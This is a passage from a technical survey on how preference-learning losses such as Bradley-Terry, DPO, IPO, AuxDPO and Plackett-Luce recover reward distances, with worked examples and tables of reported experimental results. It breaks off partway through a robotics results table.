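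To isolate the effect of margins, they replaced the true scores in their artificial data with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest gaps. Accuracy rose, especially in small datasets and on the pairs that had been closest together, but the advantage nearly disappeared with enough data. Because the gain came from training on the wrong distances, a developer who needs only the order may prefer such data, but it would be worse for someone who needs the original distances.

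In the same setting, low connectivity was a useful warning sign of poor accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues varied how often the rejected responses had low or high scores. Extreme choices in either direction reduced connectivity, λ, from about 3 or 4 to below 0.04, and accuracy was poor. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, however, because λ describes the worst case.

They also compared four real datasets. They trained a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, with new labels from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model.

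| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

All four models used the same loss and the same network, so the eight-point spread comes from the data. Pukdee and colleagues attribute it to both margin and connectivity. SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit, has the highest connectivity, while UltraFeedback has larger margins and the best accuracy.

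Four datasets are too few to establish this explanation. UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test pairs came from the same source, and PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity. The accuracy also measures only agreement with Skywork's order, not whether the learned distances were right.

### How the choice of pairs sets the distances

Developers often build preference pairs by generating N responses to a prompt, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out which reward the Bradley-Terry loss recovers from such pairs, assuming the judge always picks the response with the highest true reward.

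The calculation is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same generator. The preferred and rejected responses are then independent, so the recovered reward is the log ratio of their distributions. Let F(y) be the probability that a random response is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. If the preferred response is the best of N draws and no two distinct responses tie, it is y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. Dividing this by the generator's probability for y and taking the logarithm gives the recovered reward, up to an offset that depends only on the prompt.

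This reward always has the right order, but its distances depend on N and on the generator. Take the example's responses a, b and c, with true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and suppose the generator produces each with probability 1/3. For N = 2, the probabilities of being the best are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The recovered gap between a and b is log(5/3), or 0.51, and the gap between b and c is log 3, or 1.10. The same calculation for other cases gives:

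| Source of the reward | Gap between a and b | Gap between b and c |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 |
| Best of 2, equal probabilities | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| Best of 4, equal probabilities | 1.47 | 2.71 |
| Best of 4, probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.57 |

In every case, the larger true gap is recovered as the smaller one. Raising the true reward of *a* from 3 to 300 would not change any recovered figure, because a perfect judge would make the same choices. The recovered distances measure how highly a response ranks among the generator's outputs. Human judges make mistakes, so their choices would also contain some information about the true gaps.

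In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N candidates as the preferred one, and is either a random pick or the worst of them. The preferred response then always has the higher true reward, so a given pair always gets the same label. Widening the margin between their scores therefore always lowers the loss, and only the limits of the model keep the margin finite. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for models with bounded scores, the result approaches that of the independent case as N grows.

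As N increases, the recovered margins grow roughly in proportion, which makes the order easier to learn. But connectivity can fall exponentially, because more comparisons involve the top response and few remain between middling ones. On artificial data, pairs from the best of 2 matched or beat those from larger N once there were 8,192 triplets. With 131,072 triplets, accuracy was up to 10 points higher with the best of 2 than with the best of 8.

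On UltraFeedback prompts, a larger N (the number of responses generated per pair) improved accuracy when pairs were scarce. With more pairs, smaller N matched larger N but did not surpass it. Training on 2,048 best-of-16 pairs gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 best-of-2 pairs, but required twice as many generated responses. Developers can therefore choose N according to whether labels or generated responses cost more.

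The mix of generated responses also matters because the margin between two responses grows with the share of outputs that rank between them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding more high-scoring ones reduced it. Pukdee and colleagues say this is because the comparisons that matter for safety are between harmful and acceptable answers. The loss and the judge stayed the same, so the change in accuracy came from the selection of responses.

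### Whether order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks any two responses as the true reward does. It doesn't have to match the size of the difference between their true rewards. By the standard of Skalse and colleagues, leaving that size undetermined is harmless when the model is used to pick the best of several responses.

The argument also holds when labelers don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, as long as they are right more often when the difference in reward is larger. An audit in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers some support for this assumption, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators record how strong each preference is. Among pairs where all annotators but one were known to agree on the winner, the remaining annotator agreed with them 3.65 percentage points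 more often when the others' preferences were stronger. The audit doesn't show that equal steps on the preference-strength scale correspond to equal differences in reward.

Sun and colleagues prove that a model that matches the labels will also tend to match the true order, but the guarantee is weak. At one setting of its constants, it ensures the right order on just under 75% of pairs. Even this requires the model to match 99.75% of the labels and the annotators to be right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another far too often to meet the requirement on annotators.

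The Bradley-Terry loss is optional if only the order of the responses matters. Sun and colleagues split each pair into two examples, marking the preferred response as a win and the rejected one as a loss, and train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won. The score is the classifier's logit, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the predicted probability of a win. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and responses are paired at random, this logit is at least the true reward minus a constant, but differences between logits need not equal differences between rewards.

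In the running example, suppose each response meets the others for its prompt equally often. Response a wins 92% of its comparisons, b wins 43% and c wins 16%, so the classifier gives them logits of 2.40, −0.30 and −1.67. For the other prompt, d and e get 1 and −1. The order within each prompt is right, but the gap between b and c is 1.37 and the gap between d and e is 2, although both true gaps are 1. Response a also gets a higher logit than d, even though d's true reward is twice as large, because a faced weaker opponents.

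Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two datasets covering helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing "golden" reward model stood in for the true reward and produced the labels, with controlled amounts of noise. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the golden model scored its choice.

The classifiers did better overall, and their advantage held for datasets of 5,000 to 40,000 labels. They were also more robust to noise, which ranged from 5% to 38% wrong labels. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Some of the classifiers used decision trees, which changes the model as well as the loss. Others used the same kind of neural network as the Bradley-Terry models and the same labels, so that comparison isolates the training method. (In separate runs,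 labels that compared responses to different prompts improved results further, but this changes the data.)

The simulated labelers followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a wrong assumption about the noise cannot explain the classifiers' advantage. The advantage more likely comes from how the two methods behave with limited, noisy data. The test also scored only the choice of a good response, so more accurate distances would not have helped the Bradley-Terry models.

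Those distances do matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where scores with the right order but the wrong spacing lead to a different policy. Order consistency therefore supports replacing the Bradley-Terry loss when a system picks the best of several responses, but not when it trains a policy on the size of the scores.

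## What DPO's implicit reward recovers

DPO trains a language model with the same logistic loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model, so its rewards have the same limits. Repeated noisy labels can reveal the distances between rewards for the same prompt, but no number of labels can reveal an offset shared by all of that prompt's responses. DPO is further limited because each response's score must come from the probability that a language model assigns to it.

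### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

For each prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where both sums run over all possible responses. This is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), everything fits under one logarithm. Substituting the earlier formula, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), gives

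J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum.

As before, solving this formula for the reward gives the implicit reward plus β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues put that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's score. The β log Z(x) terms cancel within a pair, and the loss becomes

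−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The cancellation is what makes DPO practical, because computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response.

In the running example, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, log Z(x) is 2.07. Under the optimal policy, the implicit rewards of a, b and c are 0.93, −1.07 and −2.07. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z(x), so the gaps of 2 and 1 between them equal the true gaps.

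Every language model has an implicit reward relative to a reference model, even if it was not trained with DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a policy is always the KL-regularized optimum for its own implicit reward. That reward may still differ from the reward that produced the preference labels.

### When DPO matches RLHF

DPO reaches the same policy as reward modeling followed by reinforcement learning when the language model can represent the optimal policy, the comparisons cover the responses the policy could produce, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

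Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when the labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite reward minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss. The Bradley-Terry loss of a reward r equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for r, so the two minimizations are the same problem. The labels need to follow the Bradley-Terry model only for the shared answer to be the true reward. If the preferences contain cycles, for example, both methods find the same closest approximation.

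Coverage determines whether the solution is unique. Suppose labelers compare only a and b, and the reward margin between them is 2. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the loss is lowest whenever a is 7.4 times as likely as b. The correct policy satisfies this, but so does one with probabilities of 0.44, 0.06 and 0.50 for a, b and c. Under that policy, c has the highest implicit reward, although its true reward is the lowest. Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many solutions. They prove that their own loss, described below, has a unique solution if the compared responses are exactly those the reference model can produce.

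An explicit reward model's score for c would also be unreliable. In RLHF, however, the KL penalty still applies to c during reinforcement learning, whereas the DPO loss doesn't contain c's probability.

### Labels without noise

Unanimous labels push a Bradley-Terry margin toward infinity, and in DPO an infinite margin means the rejected response has probability zero. This happens for every positive β, so increasing the KL penalty does not keep the policy near the reference model.

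A single label per pair has the same effect, even when people disagree. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularize the reward model and it underfits the labels, which keeps its scores finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let h be the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so that βh is the implicit margin. The IPO loss for a pair is

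(h − 1/(2β))².

The IPO loss is lowest when the implicit margin βh equals 1/2. For two responses with equal reference probabilities and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO gives it a probability of 1 at all three values of β.

Azar and colleagues also trained policies over three options on the preferences a over b, b over c and a over c, each observed once. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged to always choosing a at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. Both methods had the same data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss, although these policies were not language models.

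IPO's margins are finite, but with enough labels the reward it recovers for a response is the probability that the response beats a random one from the distribution that supplied the comparisons, not the Bradley-Terry reward. If that distribution gives a, b and c equal probability, and a tie between identical responses counts as half a win, their IPO rewards are 0.78, 0.45 and 0.27. The gaps are 0.33 and 0.18, close to the true ratio of 2 to 1. But if a's true reward rose from 3 to 300, the gap between a and b would grow only to 0.42, because a win probability cannot exceed 1.

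This target exists even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. But with a single label per pair, IPO's loss pushes the margin toward 1/2 whether the preference was strong or weak. This keeps margins finite but doesn't supply the missing information about how large they should be.

### Policies that cannot express the reward

The derivation assumes the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this restriction can make DPO fail even with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and perfect optimization.

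The example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so all three responses start out equally likely. Increasing θ makes y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely.

The implicit margin of y₁ over y₃ is βθ, that of y₂ over y₃ is −βθ, and that of y₁ over y₂ is 2βθ. The true margins are 1, 2 and −1, and no value of θ matches them all. As with any Bradley-Terry fit, DPO settles on the closest available approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data:

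| Comparison | True margin | Nearly all data compare y₁ with y₃ | Equal numbers of each pair | Nearly all data compare y₁ with y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₂ over y₁ | 1 | −2 | 0.85 | 1 |
| y₂ over y₃ | 2 | −1 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| y₁ over y₃ | 1 | 1 | −0.43 | −0.5 |

When nearly all the data compare y₁ with y₃, DPO fits that margin correctly by increasing θ. But a larger θ also lowers the probability of y₂, the best response. The policy then ranks y₁ above y₂, and at β = 10 its average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. If the other two pairs are equally common, this reversal requires only about 3.6 times as many comparisons of y₁ with y₃ as of each other pair.

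Reward modeling followed by reinforcement learning (RLHF) would avoid this outcome. A reward model with a separate score for each response would recover all three margins, whatever the mix of pairs. Reinforcement learning would then set θ to about −1/(2β), which raises the average reward to 2.02 at β = 10. The policy is equally restricted in both methods, but in RLHF the restriction applies only after the reward has been learned.

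Gopalan and colleagues note that the reference policy here gives every response a probability of one third, so coverage is not the problem. They conclude that good coverage does not guarantee the best policy.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each training response, so the loss uses the implicit margin plus δ(y_w) − δ(y_l). Without a constraint, these numbers could fit the labels on their own and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that leave the RLHF solution unchanged under an approximation that is accurate when β is large.

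In the example, the constraint requires y₁ and y₂ to have the same δ. Setting δ to 1.5 for y₁ and y₂ and to 0 for y₃, with βθ = −0.5, reproduces all three true margins. The result no longer depends on the mix of pairs, and the policy is the one RLHF would find.

AuxDPO fixes the policy but not the implicit reward. The δ values belong to training responses and are not used after training. The final policy still has the margins in the last column of the table, which put y₁ and y₃ in the wrong order. A developer who wants to score new responses would still need a separate reward model.

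Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO on language models, using the same preference pairs for both. Before preference training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller when the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%.

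They also measured how often each policy gave the preferred response a higher probability on RewardBench 2, a later version of the reward-model benchmark. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the change in accuracy relative to the untrained model was:

| Model | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8.2% | +18.4% |

The gains come from the form of the loss, since the data were the same. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when only a small part of the network was trainable, which is consistent with the explanation. But the extra variables could also help in other ways, such as by reducing the effect of mistaken labels, and none of these tests compares the learned rewards with known true ones.

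### Why the preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the reference model gives each response in a pair a probability of 0.01, and β is 1. If training lowers the preferred response's probability to 0.005 and the rejected one's to 0.0005, the implicit margin rises from 0 to 2.3 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. Both responses are now less likely, and the probability they lost has moved to responses outside the pair.

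A fall in the preferred response's probability is sometimes correct. In the running example, labelers prefer b to c 73% of the time, but the optimal policy lowers b's probability from 0.33 to 0.11 because a is much better than either. The fall is a problem when the probability moves to worse responses, and comparisons within the pair cannot prevent that.

*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the KL penalty. It shows that the same derivation still yields the standard DPO loss when RLHF's penalty is replaced with one that covers only the responses in the dataset. Unlike a true KL divergence, this partial penalty can be negative, so a policy can improve its objective by making all the dataset's responses less likely.

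They also prove that if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as one in the dataset, the optimum of the modified objective gives the response in the dataset at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet because a dataset may contain only two of the many possible responses to a prompt.

The result applies to the modified objective, so it doesn't prove that DPO training must lower these probabilities. In Asadi and colleagues' experiments, the summed log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses fell sharply, but a larger β still kept the policy closer to the reference model across its full range of outputs. Asadi and colleagues suggest that training puts little pressure on the policy to change responses very different from those in the dataset.

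Other work addresses the balance between preferred and rejected responses. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to rejected responses dominating the loss, and bounds their influence. *BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead balances the training of the two responses. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 28.9% accuracy on mathematical reasoning tasks with BPO, compared with 18.8% with DPO, which is evidence of a better policy but not of a more accurate reward.

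Lowering both scores in a pair by the same amount is harmless for an explicit reward model, since it only changes the prompt offset. DPO's implicit reward is more constrained because probabilities must add up to 1. When the compared responses lose probability overall, other responses must gain it, and their implicit rewards rise even though no labeler preferred them.

### Ranking by probability

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a preference-tuned model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. The models included Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and two models trained with DPO, Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B.

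Response length explains part of this result. A longer response usually has a lower total probability, and labelers often prefer longer responses. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several labels per pair, the four models had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the accuracies to 53% or 54%.

Ranking accuracy differs from the pair accuracy of the implicit reward, because the implicit reward compares each probability with the reference model's. Chen and colleagues derive the ratio that perfect training would produce:

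π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β),

where α is the share of people who prefer y_w. Suppose the reference model makes c ten times as likely as b, and β is 1. Since 73.1% of labelers prefer b, perfect training multiplies b's relative probability by 2.7. Response c is still 3.7 times as likely as b, so the pair counts as a ranking error, although the implicit margin is exactly right.

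A low ranking accuracy can therefore result from the reference model's influence even when the reward has no error. Chen and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much of the shortfall this influence could explain. With perfect training, the four models on AlpacaFarm would have had a median ranking accuracy of 93% to 99% across a range of β values, without adjusting for length. The models' actual accuracy was 40% to 42%, so the reference model's influence explains only a small part of the shortfall.

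They ran DPO on HH-RLHF with three models to see what happens during training. In the run they describe in detail, with Pythia 2.8B, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mostly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

They also prove that training corrects a misranked pair only when the pair's loss falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the logarithm of the ratio of the rejected response's reference probability to the preferred one's. The loss starts at 0.693. With β = 0.1, it must fall to 0.313 if c is 10, and to 0.007 if c is 50. Such values of c are not extreme for text, because a 10% difference in probability per token (a word or part of a word) adds up to a c of about 10 over 100 tokens and about 50 over 500.

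A loss of 0.007 requires an implicit margin of 5, which corresponds to 99.3% of labelers preferring the same response. If the true margin is 1, DPO's implicit margin would have to be five times as large to correct the ranking. Improving ranking accuracy can therefore make the implicit reward less accurate.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, propose a loss that directly targets ranking accuracy. They describe DPO as requiring the policy's own log-probability margin to exceed a threshold set by the reference model. When the reference model favors the rejected response, that threshold is negative, so training can weaken before the policy ranks the pair correctly. AMaPO instead sets a large threshold for misranked pairs and a threshold of zero for correctly ranked ones. They report better ranking accuracy and downstream performance. There is no reason to expect more accurate distances, because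 the threshold depends on the model's current mistakes rather than on how strongly people prefer a response.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection to the reference model's role. It proves that if DPO, IPO or a similar loss brings the policy closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. RLHF's objective has much the same property, since its optimum equals the reference model only when all responses to a prompt have equal rewards. The objection therefore applies mainly to the KL-regularized objective, and would hold even if DPO recovered the reward perfectly.

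*RMGAP*, a more recent benchmark, tests the implicit reward itself. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO averaged 55.4 out of 100, against 70.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model of similar size. On a second measure, they scored 31.1 and 49.2. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the implicit reward.

### Implicit and explicit reward models on the same data

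The original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the same data, loss and initial language model for both, so the models differed only in how they computed a reward. The explicit model applied a linear layer to its internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit model used the log-ratio of probabilities.

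Their explanation starts with what one training step does to a response outside the training pair. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that the representations stay fixed. For an explicit model, the reward of the new response then changes by

η · g · ⟨h, h_w − h_l⟩,

where η is the step size, g is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label, and h, h_w and h_l represent the new, preferred and rejected responses. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is larger when two representations point in similar directions. A new response gains reward if the model represents it as more like the preferred response than the rejected one. Since these representations reflect meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred response should gain too.

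When training updates an implicit model, the change in a response's reward also depends on its exact tokens. Suppose the preferred response begins with "Yes" and a paraphrase begins with "Sure". The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely can make "Sure" less likely and lower the paraphrase's reward, even though the two openings mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, an implicit model never gets better than chance at ranking tokens that did not appear in training, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if its representations are good.

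They first tested this on prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy averaged only about 2% across four language models. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases in reverse.

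In a larger experiment, the researchers trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They tested the models on new examples from the same dataset, on versions of those examples that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated to change the wording, and on two new subjects, mathematics and code. They then repeated the experiment with RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, as the training data. This time, other mathematics problems served as the change in wording, and general chat and code were the new subjects.

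| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better than the implicit ones when the wording changed, as the theory predicts. They also did better on new UltraFeedback examples, which Razin and colleagues attribute to differences in wording between training and test responses. But the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, and the token-level explanation does not account for that advantage.

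Razin and colleagues also proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to generate them. This contradicts another common explanation, that its task is harder because it must learn to do both. An implicit model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while multiplying the total probability of correct answers by at most e^(δ/β), so if that probability was tiny before training, it can stay tiny.

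An experiment confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but could not generate any correct routes.

The researchers tested two other explanations for the gap, and neither accounted for it. An implicit reward depends on the representations of partial responses, which could be misleading, so they trained explicit models on those representations as well. They also removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

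### Which failures a contrastive loss could address

Training an explicit reward model with the same within-pair loss shows whether a failure comes from using the policy as the reward. If the failure remains, it comes from the loss or the data. Unanimous labels still push the margin toward infinity, responses that nobody compared still have undetermined scores, and prompt offsets still cancel out of the loss. Fixing the first problem doesn't require a contrastive loss, since IPO keeps margins finite while still using one pair at a time.

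Two failures arise from using the policy as the reward model. In the three-response example, giving each response a separate score removes the preference reversal. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, using an explicit reward greatly reduces the sensitivity to wording. Applying a contrastive loss to the same log-ratios would fix neither failure, because the policy would still have one parameter for three responses, and training would still raise the probability of one token at the expense of its synonyms.

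The loss and the policy both contribute to the falling probability of preferred responses. A within-pair loss allows the probabilities of both responses to fall together, and because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, the total probability of responses outside the pair then rises. A loss that also compares those outside responses could limit this rise, but only with information about how good they are.

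## Contrasting one response with many

The simplest contrastive loss compares a preferred response with several other candidates for the same prompt. A labeler picks the best candidate or ranks them all, and the loss assigns a probability to the whole choice or ranking. Each prompt supplies more comparisons, but rewards for different prompts still don't share a scale. In many experiments on language and image models, these losses also use numerical ratings that the pairwise baseline doesn't get, so a better result may come from the ratings rather than the loss.

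### From two candidates to many

Suppose a labeler picks y₀ from the candidates y₀, y₁, …, y_K. Applied to rewards, the InfoNCE loss is

−log[exp(r(x, y₀)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))],

where the sum runs over all K + 1 candidates. The fraction is a softmax. Its denominator, the normalizer, makes the candidates' probabilities add up to 1. In the running example, the labeler picks a with probability 0.844, as calculated earlier, b with probability 0.114 and c with probability 0.042. If the labeler picks a, the loss at the true rewards is 0.170.

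The K-wise loss described earlier extends this to a full ranking. It is based on the Plackett-Luce model, in which the probability of ranking y₁ first, y₂ second and so on down to y_K is

∏ₖ exp(r(x, yₖ)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r(x, yⱼ)).

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) points out that the corresponding loss is InfoNCE summed over the ranks. (The formula can also rank whole comparisons instead of responses, which is how Kaufmann and colleagues use it.)

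With two candidates, InfoNCE and Plackett-Luce both become the Bradley-Terry loss. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x, y₁)) gives

exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

In the Plackett-Luce formula, the second factor is 1 because only one response remains.

### What the extra candidates add

An InfoNCE training step lowers the score of each losing candidate in proportion to the probability the model gives it. At the true rewards, when a is chosen, the step lowers b by 0.114 and c by 0.042. Two separate Bradley-Terry pairs, a over b and a over c, would lower them by nearly the same amounts, 0.119 and 0.047.

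The InfoNCE normalizer makes the push on each rejected response depend on the scores of all the others. If the model wrongly scores b at 3, level with a, the InfoNCE push on c falls to 0.024, because b now adds as much to the normalizer as a does. In separate pairs, the push on c would stay at 0.047.

The number of comparisons per prompt matters more than this interaction. If labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model, one ranking of a, b and c is nearly as informative as three independent labels, one for each pair. To estimate the reward gaps with the same precision, one needs 6% to 14% more rankings than sets of three labels. The labeler reads three responses for each ranking, compared with six for three separate labels.

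None of these comparisons reveals the prompt offset c(x). Adding c(x) to every candidate's reward multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(c(x)), so the factor cancels. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes this invariance for Plackett-Luce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore wrong that listwise models (models trained on whole rankings) "learn absolute reward scale" while pairwise ones learn only differences. A single ranking also doesn't record how much better the first response is than the third. As with pairs, the distances between rewards come from how often labelers' choices differ.

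Those distances depend on a strong assumption, Luce's choice axiom. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) states that, under this axiom, the choice between two objects does not depend on which other objects are present. Near-duplicate responses can violate it. Suppose the candidates are *a*, *b* and a close paraphrase of *b*. A labeler who treats the paraphrases as one option might still pick *a* in 88% of trials and each version of *b* in 6%. InfoNCE would then recover a gap of 2.69 between *a* and *b* instead of the true gap of 2. Comparing *a* with *b* alone would avoid this error, so collecting larger sets can make the distances less accurate.

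### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers can use either a listwise or a pairwise loss on listwise data. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the two usual options: fitting the Plackett-Luce model, or splitting each ranking into pairs and using the Bradley-Terry loss. Statisticians call the second option rank breaking. If the labeler names only a winner, the usual split pairs the winner with each of the other responses, as *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) explains.

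Both splits recover the right distances if labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model, because the model is consistent across subsets. In the running example, the three rankings that put b above c have probabilities of 0.617, 0.109 and 0.005, which add up to 0.731, the Bradley-Terry probability for that pair.

Other ways of splitting can bias the estimate. The table below gives the gaps that the Bradley-Terry loss would recover from unlimited Plackett-Luce rankings of a, b and c, depending on which pairs the developer keeps.

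| Pairs kept from each ranking | Gap between a and b | Gap between b and c |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 2 | 1 |
| First over each of the others | 2 | 1 |
| Neighbors only (first over second, second over third) | 1.61 | 0.90 |
| First over last only | 3.74 | 1.08 |

The last two rows are wrong because the ranking determines which pairs are kept. If labelers rank c first and b last, for example, the first-over-last split drops both comparisons that involve a. The last row matters in practice because Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multi-Preference Optimization* that standard DPO implementations keep only the most and least preferred responses to each prompt. With three candidates, the Bradley-Terry model fits these pairs perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the error.

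Keeping every pair avoids the bias but loses some efficiency, because pairs from one ranking are not independent. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the Plackett-Luce fit with InstructGPT's method of splitting each ranking into pairs. It proves that, when rewards are linear in known features, both methods converge to the true reward parameters and the Plackett-Luce fit has the smaller error in large samples.

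They also simulated rankings of four and nine responses, with 10 to 500 rankings and three reward parameters. The Plackett-Luce fit had the smaller parameter error as the sample grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four. This experiment measured recovery directly and used the same data for both losses, so the gain comes from the form of the loss. But the gain is in precision and disappears with unlimited data. It is also small for three responses. In the running example, splitting rankings into pairs requires 0.2% to 9% more rankings for the same precision, depending on the gap.

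An efficiency advantage of this size may not carry over to a full training system. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on rankings from GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranked sets of three, four or five images by how far the task had progressed. They fitted a reward model either to the whole ranking or to all the pairs in it.

| Task | Ranking size | Success, whole ranking | Success, split into pairs |
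|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open a drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close a door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close a door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close a door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press a button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press a button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
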